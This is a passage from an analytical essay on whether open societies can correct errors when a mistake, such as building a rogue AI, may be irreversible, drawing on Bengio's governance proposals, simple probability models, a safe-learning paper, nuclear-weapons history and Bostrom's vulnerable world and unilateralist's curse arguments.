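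The proposal for several labs raises a different problem, because each additional lab is another that could produce a rogue AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each lab has a 2% chance of doing so. Among five independent labs, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. The network is then safer than a single lab only if the other labs would contain the rogue system about four times out of five. This comparison is a little unfair to Bengio, who expected other people to build dangerous systems whatever the network did, so the world would need defenders anyway. But he also wanted the labs to share their methods. Sharing more would help them keep up with one another's systems in case one went rogue, but it would also make them more likely to have the same flaws.

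### Bengio's later views

In a 2024 paper, *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio used language closer to Popper's, warning that totalitarian regimes "lack good self-correcting mechanisms" and might allow a rogue AI to emerge by accident. But he thought that racing to build AGI before adversaries did could greatly increase both the threat to democracy and the danger of losing control, and he again proposed a network of nonprofit labs under multilateral governance. Multilateral agreements might also reassure nuclear-armed authoritarian states that feared losing the race.

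By September 2026 Bengio was criticising how democracies themselves made these decisions. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he objected that a small group in a handful of countries was deciding matters that affect everyone. He wanted developers to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, as well as safe to deploy, so that criticism would come before a dangerous system exists. He also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, so that people in one country could learn from another's lesser failures. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he wanted to govern AI through institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards.

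He went further in October in an open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026). He wrote that neither the United States, nor China, nor any of the companies was prepared to build AI safely. He rejected the argument that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement (AI that improves its own successors) before China, and he rejected each American company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally. He also doubted that governments would regulate sufficiently in time.

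This is consistent with his earlier claim that democracies are better at weighing evidence. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build safe AI, has more than $200 million in commitments from the Canadian and German governments and looks much like one of the labs he proposed in 2023. But he now doubts that democracies are using their advantage. Having many people who interpret the evidence differently doesn't help a country if a few executives make the decision without them.

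### An illustrative model of repeated decisions

A simple model helps to separate the three advantages. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A society makes *n* risky decisions. Each goes wrong with probability *p*, and a share *q* of the errors is irreversible. Each decision therefore has a probability *pq* of ending in an irreversible mistake, and the probability of getting through all of them without one is

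(1 − *pq*)^*n*.

The table sets *q* at 1%. The value of *p* stays constant in the first three rows and falls in the last two as the society learns.

| Probability of error, *p* | Decisions, *n* | Probability of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50 | 95.1% |
| 15% | 50 | 92.8% |
| 15% | 25 | 96.3% |
| 15%, falling by a fifth after every 10 decisions | 50 | 95.1% |
| 15%, falling by a fifth after every 25 decisions | 50 | 93.5% |

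Suppose criticism in advance lets an open society make errors in 10% of its risky decisions, while a closed one makes them in 15%. If each makes 50 such decisions, the open society is more likely to survive. But if the closed society takes only half as many risks, it is more likely to survive than the open one. When the risks are small, survival depends almost entirely on the product of the number of risky decisions, the error rate and the chance that an error is fatal (*npq*), so halving the number of risky decisions helps as much as halving the error rate. The model assumes that declining a risky decision is safe, which may not be true.

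The formula does not include the speed of correction. The society in the first row can expect about five recoverable errors, and it matters a great deal to its people whether repairs take a month or twenty years. But if *p* is fixed, the probability of survival is 95.1% either way.

Correction regains some value once *p* can change. Suppose that each recoverable error, once people have noticed and understood it, makes the next decision a little safer. The probability of survival is then

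(1 − *p*₁*q*)(1 − *p*₂*q*) … (1 − *p*ₙ*q*),

where *p*₁ is the probability of error in the first decision, *p*₂ in the second, and so on. A society that corrects its errors quickly brings these numbers down sooner. In the fourth row it starts at 15% and does as well over 50 decisions as a society that starts at 10% and never improves. The slower learner in the fifth row gains much less.

The gap widens with time. Over 1,000 decisions, a society that stays at 15% has a 22% chance of survival, and one that stays at 10% has a 37% chance. The slower learner has an 83% chance and the faster one about 93%. Even a small constant risk adds up, so over a long enough period the ability to learn matters more than a good start. This result is the model's strongest support for the error-correction argument, although it assumes that *p* can keep falling indefinitely.

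It also assumes that the lessons apply to irreversible errors. People learn most easily to avoid the kinds of mistake they have seen, and all of those were recoverable. Suppose that *p* falls from 15% to 7.5% only because a society has stopped making some of its recoverable errors. The share of errors that are irreversible then rises from 1% to 2%, *pq* stays the same, and the society is no safer. But its record would look much better, which might tempt it to take more risks and so increase *n*.

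The order of the decisions also matters. Imagine that one of the 50 is far more dangerous than the rest, with half of its possible errors irreversible. If it comes first, the faster learner has a 7.5% chance of an irreversible mistake, the same as a society that never learns. If it comes last, the faster learner's risk falls to 3.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the lessons of the first 49 decisions may not apply to the fiftieth. If so, *p* for that decision is still 15%, or higher. The historical record gives some idea of how well people learn from near misses.

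### What learning theory adds

In computer science, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies a closely related problem, in which an agent has to perform well while it is still learning how its environment works. Researchers in this field usually judge an algorithm by its regret, which is how much less total reward the agent collects than a reference policy would have. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per step shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. The agent can therefore blunder often at the start, as long as the blunders become negligible in the long run.

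Most algorithms with such a guarantee essentially try every possible behaviour and keep what works. This is safe if the agent can always recover from a bad choice, either because researchers periodically return it to the start or because it can reach every state from every other. Popper's piecemeal engineer relies on much the same assumption.

Plaut and colleagues show what goes wrong when a mistake can't be undone, using a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can't ignore an untried action, because it might lead to Heaven, and can't safely try it, because it might lead to Hell. No algorithm can guarantee a good result. Some researchers avoid the difficulty by comparing the agent only with what it could still achieve from its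 current position. By that standard, an agent in Hell is doing perfectly well, because nothing it does there makes any difference and the choice that put it there isn't counted.

Their own solution is to let the agent ask a mentor for help at any step. The mentor then demonstrates what he or she would do in the same situation. The agent assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is about as safe in a similar one. It acts on its own if it has seen the mentor take the same action in a very similar situation. Otherwise it asks. It also occasionally asks at random, to improve its predictions of what the mentor would do.

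One step in the proof uses a quantity similar to the survival formula above. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. A low average risk is therefore not enough, and the total extra risk compared with the mentor's has to shrink towards zero. The algorithm achieves this by using a stricter standard of similarity the longer the agent will operate. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average performance then approaches the mentor's, and that it needs to ask the mentor less and less often. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an environment with irreversible errors and an unlimited number of possible situations.

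The guarantee can require the agent to ask for help often. If it takes *k* numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions over *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*k* + 1)/(2*k* + 2). With *k* = 10 and a million steps, the bound is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constant factors, which is more than half the number of steps.

The impossibility result applies to politics better than the remedy does. If nothing distinguishes a safe choice from a disastrous one, no constitution can guarantee that a country will choose well. Governments are seldom in that position because they usually have some evidence, but debate can only make good use of the evidence that exists.

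The remedy requires a mentor, and nobody has experience managing AI systems that outperform people at everything. Many experts know something relevant, and an open society makes it easier for them to speak. But they disagree, and somebody has to choose among them. The theorem guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, even if the mentor is wrong, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be nearly as reckless.

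The agent also has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure the similarity between situations perfectly, and they acknowledge that this is a major unsolved problem even for machines. In politics, people often disagree about how similar situations are, as Narayanan and Kapoor do with Yudkowsky and Soares. The agent can also pause at every step until an adviser answers, but a government cannot do so while rival states and companies carry on.

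Finally, the theorem covers criticism in advance but not learning from lesser failures, because the agent learns only from its mentor and never from the results of its own actions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that future work might add experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, such as surviving serious food poisoning and becoming more careful about food. A society without a reliable mentor on advanced AI would have to depend heavily on such experiences, for which the theorem offers no guarantee.

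## Do democracies prevent disasters better than autocracies?

If the first mistake may be impossible to correct, the error-correction argument depends mainly on criticism in advance and on learning from smaller failures. Whether democracies do either better is partly a historical question. Most of the evidence concerns famines, storms and epidemics, which leave many survivors. The closest cases to an irreversible gamble with technology come from the history of nuclear weapons.

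### Famines

The best-known claim in this field comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) and earlier work that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, however poor. As evidence, he compared cases, above all India and China. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule. Since independence in 1947, India has had severe droughts but no famine on that scale. In China, the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward of 1958 killed about 30 million people by the estimate Sen used, and the government kept its disastrous policies in place for three years.

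Sen gave two reasons for the difference. A government that has to win elections risks losing office if it lets voters starve, and a free press reports where people are starving. In China, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. At the height of the famine, leaders in Beijing believed they had 100 million more tonnes of grain than they did. Like Popper's planner, who has silenced complaints, they could not find out what their plan was doing.

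Sen also saw that the mechanism fails against chronic hunger, which rarely makes headlines or embarrasses ministers the way famine does. In 1989 he and Jean Drèze calculated that about 3.9 million fewer Indians would have died each year if India had had China's lower death rate. Ordinary deprivation in India was therefore killing as many extra people every eight years as the Chinese famine had killed.

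Critics have focused on the word "functioning". Olivier Rubin (2009) pointed to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. Far fewer died than in China, and a defender of Sen can reply that these democracies were not functioning properly. But if a famine is enough to show that a democracy isn't functioning, Sen's claim is true by definition. The weaker claim that very large famines have happened under dictators or colonial rulers, or in wartime, still holds. The comparison cannot show how much of this is due to democracy, since most democracies have also been richer and more peaceful.

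Famine is also an easy test. Governments have seen many famines. Food prices rise and families sell their animals well before large numbers of people die, and officials know that cash, grain and paid relief work will help. A government that reacts late can still save most of those at risk. The success Sen credits to democracy therefore comes more from quick correction after the first harm than from foresight.

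### Natural disasters and COVID-19

The economist Matthew Kahn (2005) examined deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 and found fewer deaths in democracies and in countries with better institutions. Rich countries also had fewer deaths than poor ones, though they had about as many disasters. He estimated that a country of 100 million people would have about 760 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per head rose from $2,000 to $14,000.

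*State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) reviews the empirical literature and likewise finds that democracy and good government reduce vulnerability, while corruption increases it. It also finds that countries with a larger public sector are better at preventing extreme events from doing harm. Voters can demand flood defences, but a capable, honest administration has to build them. Such administrations are more common in democracies, so the effect of democracy itself is hard to isolate. Cuba, a one-party state, is known for evacuating people efficiently before hurricanes. Myanmar's generals, by contrast, obstructed foreign aid after a cyclone killed well over 100,000 people in 2008. We cannot infer from Kahn's data or these cases how a country would handle a danger it had not faced before.

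COVID-19 looked like a better test because it was new and reached nearly every country within months. Researchers got conflicting results. Gabriel Cepaluni, Michael Dorsch and Réka Branyiczki studied the first 100 days and found that more democratic countries had more deaths per head, and had them sooner. Yusuke Narita and Ayumi Sudo found the same pattern for 2020 as a whole. They used five sets of instrumental variables (factors that predict how democratic a country is but should not otherwise affect its death toll) and concluded that democracy itself was a cause. They argued that this was because democracies began with weaker and narrower restrictions.

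These results rely on official death counts, which governments can falsify. Researchers can get around this problem by using excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal year. Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper compared the two measures and found signs that autocracies had deliberately under-reported deaths. Vageesh Jain, Jonathan Clarke and Thomas Beaney studied 78 countries and found that the more democratic ones had lower excess mortality. But countries that publish reliable figures on total deaths are not a random sample, and the autocracies with the worst records may be missing.

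Democracies also undercounted COVID-19 deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that India had 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about ten times its official COVID-19 toll. The Indian government disputed the estimate. In a study of 177 countries, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found that infection rates were lower in countries with more trust in government and between citizens, but had no clear relationship with democracy.

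China's experience shows why an average over regimes may mislead. At the end of December 2019, the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in Wuhan about the disease. Police reprimanded him, and the city locked down about three weeks later. China then kept deaths very low for almost three years, with restrictions few democracies would accept. When it abruptly dropped them in December 2022, many old people were poorly vaccinated, and one research team estimated that 1.87 million more people than usual died within two months. The pandemic gives some support to the claim that autocracies hide errors, but much less to the claim that democracies prevent disasters.

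### The Trinity test

The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, is the nearest thing on record to a democracy risking an irreversible mistake. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) traces the fear that a single test could kill everyone to the summer of 1942, when a small group of American physicists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller was studying how to build a bomb. Teller noticed that the explosion would produce temperatures never before reached on Earth. The heat might make nuclei in the air or the sea fuse, and if each fusion released enough energy to cause others, the reaction would spread around the world.

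Oppenheimer took the threat seriously enough to cross the country by train and consult his superior, Arthur Compton, at a lakeside house in Michigan. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. They still let work on the bomb continue while physicists investigated.

The physics came down to a race between heating and cooling. Hot nitrogen nuclei collide, and some fuse and release energy. Meanwhile, hot electrons lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the nuclei release energy faster than the electrons radiate it away. Physicists expressed the margin as

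safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production,

so that ignition requires a value below 1.

Hans Bethe, who would soon head the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, quickly found that the danger of igniting the atmosphere was extremely small, and Emil Konopinski later made more detailed calculations. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe a secret report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, the year after the Trinity test. The three physicists deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts, but still found that the air would lose energy faster than it produced it at every temperature. The safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, fell to about 1.6 only at around 100 billion degrees. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to burn more than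 a thousand tonnes of nuclear material completely, while the Trinity device contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

The calculation was right, but according to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody had measured the most important number in it, which was how likely the relevant nuclei were to fuse. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured this in the 1950s, without being told why, and found that fusion was less likely than Teller's team had assumed. The 1946 report had called for further work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

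Accounts differ on how worried the scientists were about igniting the atmosphere by the time of the Trinity test. In a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, published in Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said it never crossed his mind at the test. He also said that Compton had not seen his calculations and remained uneasy. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after hearing that the odds of ignition were tiny. Horgan gives her figure as slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives it as three in a million. It also doubts how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of her quotations closely match Compton's memoir. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was simply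 impossible.

Shortly before the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether it would destroy the world. Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension, and Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, also treats it as one. Daniel Ellsberg, the former military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, told The Real News Network that Fermi seriously put the chance of some overlooked effect at about 10%. Ellsberg was not there, and the testimony of those who were makes the joke more likely. But an overlooked effect was the right thing to worry about. In 2010 Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the reason in a short formula:

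P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument).

Suppose ignition is impossible if the argument against it is sound, so the first term is zero. If there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does, the total risk is one in 100,000, more than three times the three-in-a-million figure. These numbers are invented, but any estimate of a very small risk is only as good as the argument behind it, and outside criticism is one of the best ways to find out whether that argument is flawed.

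### Who could have stopped it?

The physicists did criticise the plan in advance, but in secret. Teller raised an alarming possibility, his superiors listened, and able colleagues checked it. Ord points out that the calculations had no external review and that the reviewers wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that the project could at least have set up a "red team" to argue against proceeding and a second group to analyse the problem independently.

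As far as anyone has shown, the elected branches of the American government had no part in the decision about ignition. Ellsberg said in The Real News Network series that no scientist came forward to warn of the danger to life on Earth. Hitler did hear about a similar fear, and seems to have heard more about the worst possible outcome than the American president did. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a nuclear chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth becoming a glowing star. Ellsberg believes this helped to end the German project. Nautilus attributes its end to doubts that Germany could build a bomb in time, which is more plausible given that Hitler joked about the danger.

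Most members of Congress could not ask about the risk because they did not know about the bomb. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson explains that congressional leaders passed $800 million for it in 1944 under the heading "expediting production", and that only seven or eight legislators knew. When one of them told a journalist, the Speaker of the House said that a good American would not write about it, and the journalist kept quiet. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste, tried to send his committee to the plutonium works at Pasco. An internal memo from 1945, posted by the research institute IEER, records that officials refused the visit and that members of Congress were growing restless. The Secretary of War persuaded Truman to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan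 Project*.

People inside the project who had doubts fared little better. Joseph Rotblat joined because he feared a German bomb and left in 1944 after learning that the Germans were not building one. Ellsberg says officials threatened Rotblat with deportation if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck argued against a surprise attack on Japan. Officials classified their report as top secret, and according to CERN Courier, the public saw it only after the war.

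By the time of the test, Germany had surrendered, so the fear of a Nazi bomb no longer justified haste. Carr shows that the date was set for diplomatic reasons. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted President Truman to know the result before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. On the night of the test, rain threatened to bring concentrated fallout down on people nearby. Groves would not postpone to another day, but he and Oppenheimer delayed the explosion from 4:00 to about 5:30 a.m. to let the storm pass.

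The project took more visible care over the ordinary dangers. It exploded 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material as a rehearsal, kept 144 soldiers ready to evacuate residents, and prepared two false press releases about an exploding ammunition dump, including one to explain an evacuation. The rehearsal helped the scientists prepare for fallout, but it could not test whether nitrogen would burn, because only a nuclear explosion could produce the necessary heat.

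Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let the project make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". Those considerations are much of what the error-correction argument values in a democracy. The Trinity test therefore shows that a democracy can set aside its own advantage for the decisions where it would matter most, a worry that the political theorist Robert Dahl later took up in his work on nuclear weapons. It doesn't show that democracies are worse at avoiding irreversible mistakes, since war explains much of this disregard and an autocracy would hardly have consulted its people either.

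### Castle Bravo and the near misses

The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but nine years later their successors at Los Alamos got a related calculation badly wrong. The hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test, at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, used lithium as its main fuel. The designers assumed that only one isotope, lithium-6, would contribute energy, but lithium-7 contributed more. They predicted 5 megatons, and the bomb yielded about three times as much. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

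Ord points out that the Castle Bravo team spent much longer on its calculation than the wartime physicists had spent on the ignition question, and knew more about fusion, yet still made a major error. He therefore doubts that the earlier team could have been 99% sure of having made none. The comparison is imperfect because the Castle Bravo designers needed an accurate yield, whereas the ignition team needed only to show that losses exceeded gains, and could make pessimistic assumptions until they were satisfied. But the lithium mistake was about which reactions mattered, and a wide margin does not help if the team has left out a reaction.

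The public response to Castle Bravo is good evidence that mistakes can be corrected after the fact, though this correction took nine years and depended on a visible injury. The fishermen's illness made fallout an international issue, scientists and citizens campaigned against testing, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

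Near misses offer a chance to learn without suffering the harm. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified documents and interviews to examine how well the American military had learned from its nuclear near misses. He tested two theories. According to the first, organisations can run dangerous technology reliably through backup systems, training and learning from trial and error. The second, developed by Charles Perrow, is that serious accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Sagan expected the American nuclear record to favour the first theory but found much more support for the second.

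One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the base fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots who believed war had begun ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. In another case from the same week, the Air Force went ahead with a routine test launch of a long-range missile from California, even though it had put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base and Soviet observers might have mistaken the launch for an attack.

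Sagan identified several reasons why organisations learned so little from such episodes. The causes were often ambiguous, so an officer could describe a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. People who reported errors risked blame. Commands protected their reputations and budgets, and some reports were false or incomplete. Secrecy then prevented each part of an organisation from learning what had gone wrong in another, and prevented outsiders from checking the organisation's account. His evidence comes mostly from one country's military, and he could study only incidents that had left a trace. But the obstacles he found also appear in many other organisations, and a country's constitution does not remove them.

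The public did sometimes learn of nuclear false alarms. In November 1979 the American warning system showed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed training data into it. The press reported the error, and after further false alarms in June 1980, caused by a faulty computer chip, two senators investigated. The Soviet Union had fewer ways to force such an inquiry. In 1975 an accident near Leningrad revealed weaknesses in a type of reactor also used at Chernobyl, but the authorities did not pass the lessons on to Chernobyl's operators, whose reactor exploded in 1986. Democracies seem better at learning from failures of dangerous technology, but they lose much of this advantage when they treat the technology as a military secret.

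### Do voters reward prevention?

Besides secrecy, electoral incentives can hinder disaster prevention. A politician who spends money on prevention has to spend it now, while the benefit may come after the next election or go unnoticed because nothing happens. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) tested this by comparing disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness, even though the researchers estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. The study covers only one country and familiar disasters. Politicians would probably have even less incentive to prepare for a danger that voters have never experienced.

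The political theorist David Runciman argues that democracies are better at recovering from emergencies than at avoiding them, and that their past success makes this problem worse. In *The Confidence Trap* (2013), he examines seven crisis years between 1918 and 2008. He thinks that because democracies have always got through crises before, their citizens come to trust that they will do so again, and put off action until a crisis forces it. Runciman's history is interpretive, and seven chosen crises cannot prove a general law. If he is right, though, the error-correction argument can encourage this complacency, because citizens who accept it may expect their system to repair whatever goes wrong.

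In *Democracy and Anthropic Risk*, Špecián defends democracy against critics who think it cannot cope with man-made dangers. Useful knowledge is scattered among many people, and a central ruler can collect only a small part of it. When many people judge a question independently, their random errors tend to cancel out, so a crowd can outperform an expert. If 100 people make independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is a tenth of one person's. But if the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, averaging removes less than a third of the typical error, however many people take part.

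Špecián accepts that people often share the same errors. They favour evidence that confirms what they already believe, and they take political positions to show loyalty to a group. He also says that existing mechanisms performed poorly on climate change and COVID-19. He proposes reforming democracy, for example by drawing representatives by lot or letting voters express how strongly they feel. People could try out such institutions in online worlds and move between them. He calls this a playground because children can get hurt on one, but not so badly that they cannot try again.

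This is a reasonable, piecemeal way to improve institutions before a crisis, but institutions that did well in the playground would still face their first irreversible decision outside it. Špecián is more persuasive when he points out that critics of democracy have no attractive real alternative to offer. Democracies' poor record of foresight would favour autocracy only if autocrats had shown more foresight, and in the cases above they mostly had not.

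### The outcomes nobody records

All this evidence has a gap that better research cannot close. If a society killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the case, so the historical record contains only gambles and mistakes that humanity survived.

Suppose the risk that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere was either 1% or 50%. The world had a 99% chance of surviving in the first case and a 50% chance in the second, so its survival would ordinarily favour the lower figure by about two to one. Some philosophers think survivors cannot use this evidence, because they would find themselves alive whichever figure was true. Bostrom, Milan Ćirković and Sandberg (2010) called the resulting blind spot an "anthropic shadow". Others reply that a safer world was more likely to contain survivors, so the evidence still counts. The dispute matters little for a single test, because one success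 is weak evidence anyway.

A longer record without a disaster has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it is still compatible with great danger. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the annual risk were constant, 81 years without nuclear use would rule out, at the usual 95% level, only risks above about 3.6% a year. At a risk of 3.6% a year, the chance of getting through a century without nuclear use would be less than 3%.

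The gap in the data also distorts comparisons between regimes. If one democracy and one autocracy each took a gamble that could kill everyone, and either lost, no record of either would survive. The existing data have smaller selection effects. When a democracy makes the mistake of letting a dictator take power, as Germany did in 1933, researchers count it as an autocracy from then on and attribute the disasters that follow to autocracy. This makes democracies look better, but they disclose more of their accidents and near misses, which makes them look worse.

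Evidence from recoverable harms applies best to AI dangers that resemble a famine, where the warning signs are public, many people understand them and officials know what to do. Repeated, visible failures of released AI systems may fit this description. Gradual disempowerment is closer to chronic hunger, which India's democracy tolerated for decades because the deaths on any one day were not news. A secret attempt to build a system more capable than any before it would resemble the Trinity nuclear test, where the only people able to object were those who had calculated that it was safe.

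## Does the danger of an irreversible mistake justify less openness?

The possibility of an irreversible mistake weakens the error-correction argument, and some philosophers think it could even turn it into an argument for less openness. Open societies let many people experiment, publish and build things without asking permission, which is a good way to find mistakes as long as each one does limited harm. But if one experiment could ruin everyone, the same freedom increases the number of people who might carry it out.

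### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than good policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

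His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In his example, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the world would contain about 8,000 such people. Governments would learn a great deal from the first explosion, but other would-be attackers would too.

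Bostrom's hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent every crime that nearly everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when national security is at stake. People and governments have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

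Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He set the threshold below existential catastrophe because he thought this much harm could already outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. Survivors of such a disaster could still change course, so it would be a terrible but recoverable mistake. His hypothesis could therefore be true even if nobody ever makes an irreversible mistake. But the survivors would still have the dangerous technology, and might not survive its next use.

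A black ball could give ordinary governments a strong reason to take a terrible risk, even if nobody wants to destroy things. Nuclear weapons would have done this if the side that struck first could have escaped retaliation. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligent machines could work this way. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

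### What Bostrom does and does not conclude

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping technological progress altogether would be unrealistic and could itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would help little if one remaining fanatic could cause a disaster. He thinks the other two, extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, could together deal with most vulnerabilities.

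He describes an extreme version of the policing, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output.

Bostrom explicitly offers no judgment on whether such measures would be desirable overall, though readers often think he is recommending them. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims that the possibility of a black ball gives us a reason to want stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also gives reasons against these measures. Despots could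 use the surveillance to prevent rebellion and, in an objection Popper might have made, a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

Bostrom is less neutral about timing. Waiting until a particular danger is visible before giving up any freedom may leave too little time, because a surveillance network would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, with several independent bodies having to consent before anyone could use it. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", but argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He could be right, though whoever governs during the panic would inherit the system already built.

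Whether the danger from AI justifies mass surveillance depends largely on who could cause the disaster. Watching private citizens does little about dangers that come from states, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could even make those dangers worse. As long as only a few companies and governments can build the most capable systems, his analysis supports binding agreements among them much more than watching everyone else. The case for mass surveillance would be stronger if anyone could do comparable harm with a model running at home.

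### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can also take a dangerous step too often, simply because there are many of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which each of several actors can do something that affects all the others. Everyone wants what is best for the group, but they estimate the results differently. The person who acts tends to be the one with the most optimistic estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

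Suppose that five laboratories could each take a step that is in fact dangerous. Each judges the matter independently and has a 10% chance, *p*, of wrongly deciding that the step is safe. If any of the *N* laboratories may go ahead alone, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − 0.9^5 = 41%.

Each of the five laboratories is right nine times out of ten. If they agree to proceed only when a majority is in favour, at least three must make the same mistake for them to proceed wrongly, and the probability of that falls to 0.9%.

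The table compares four rules. "Shared errors" means that half of each laboratory's 10% error rate comes from a mistake that all five make together, such as relying on the same faulty test. The last column assumes instead that the step is safe and that each laboratory has an independent 10% chance of thinking it dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous step taken, independent errors | Dangerous step taken, shared errors | Safe step blocked |
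| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any laboratory may proceed | 41% | 28% | 0.001% |
| One laboratory decides for all | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

When some errors are shared, a majority vote is much less useful, and even requiring unanimity leaves a 5% risk. If all errors were shared, every voting rule would leave a 10% risk. AI developers probably share many errors, since they use similar methods and read the same research. Five approvals from such companies provide much less protection than five independent ones.

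Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that actors who cannot consult one another should each ask how good the step would look if all the others had decided against it, and then require stronger evidence before acting. In one version of their model, a lone actor should go ahead if it estimates the step's value to be above zero. With two possible actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least about half the typical error, and with four, only if it is at least as large as the typical error.

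### Many critics, many actors

Writers who praise open societies for correcting errors often fail to distinguish the freedom to criticise from the freedom to act. In the example, adding independent judges makes a majority decision more reliable, but the dangerous step becomes more likely when more laboratories can take it alone. A society could therefore restrict who may take certain steps while leaving everyone free to argue about them. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought".

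In 1974, American biologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They continued to debate the risks while the experiments were paused. The following February, participants in a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

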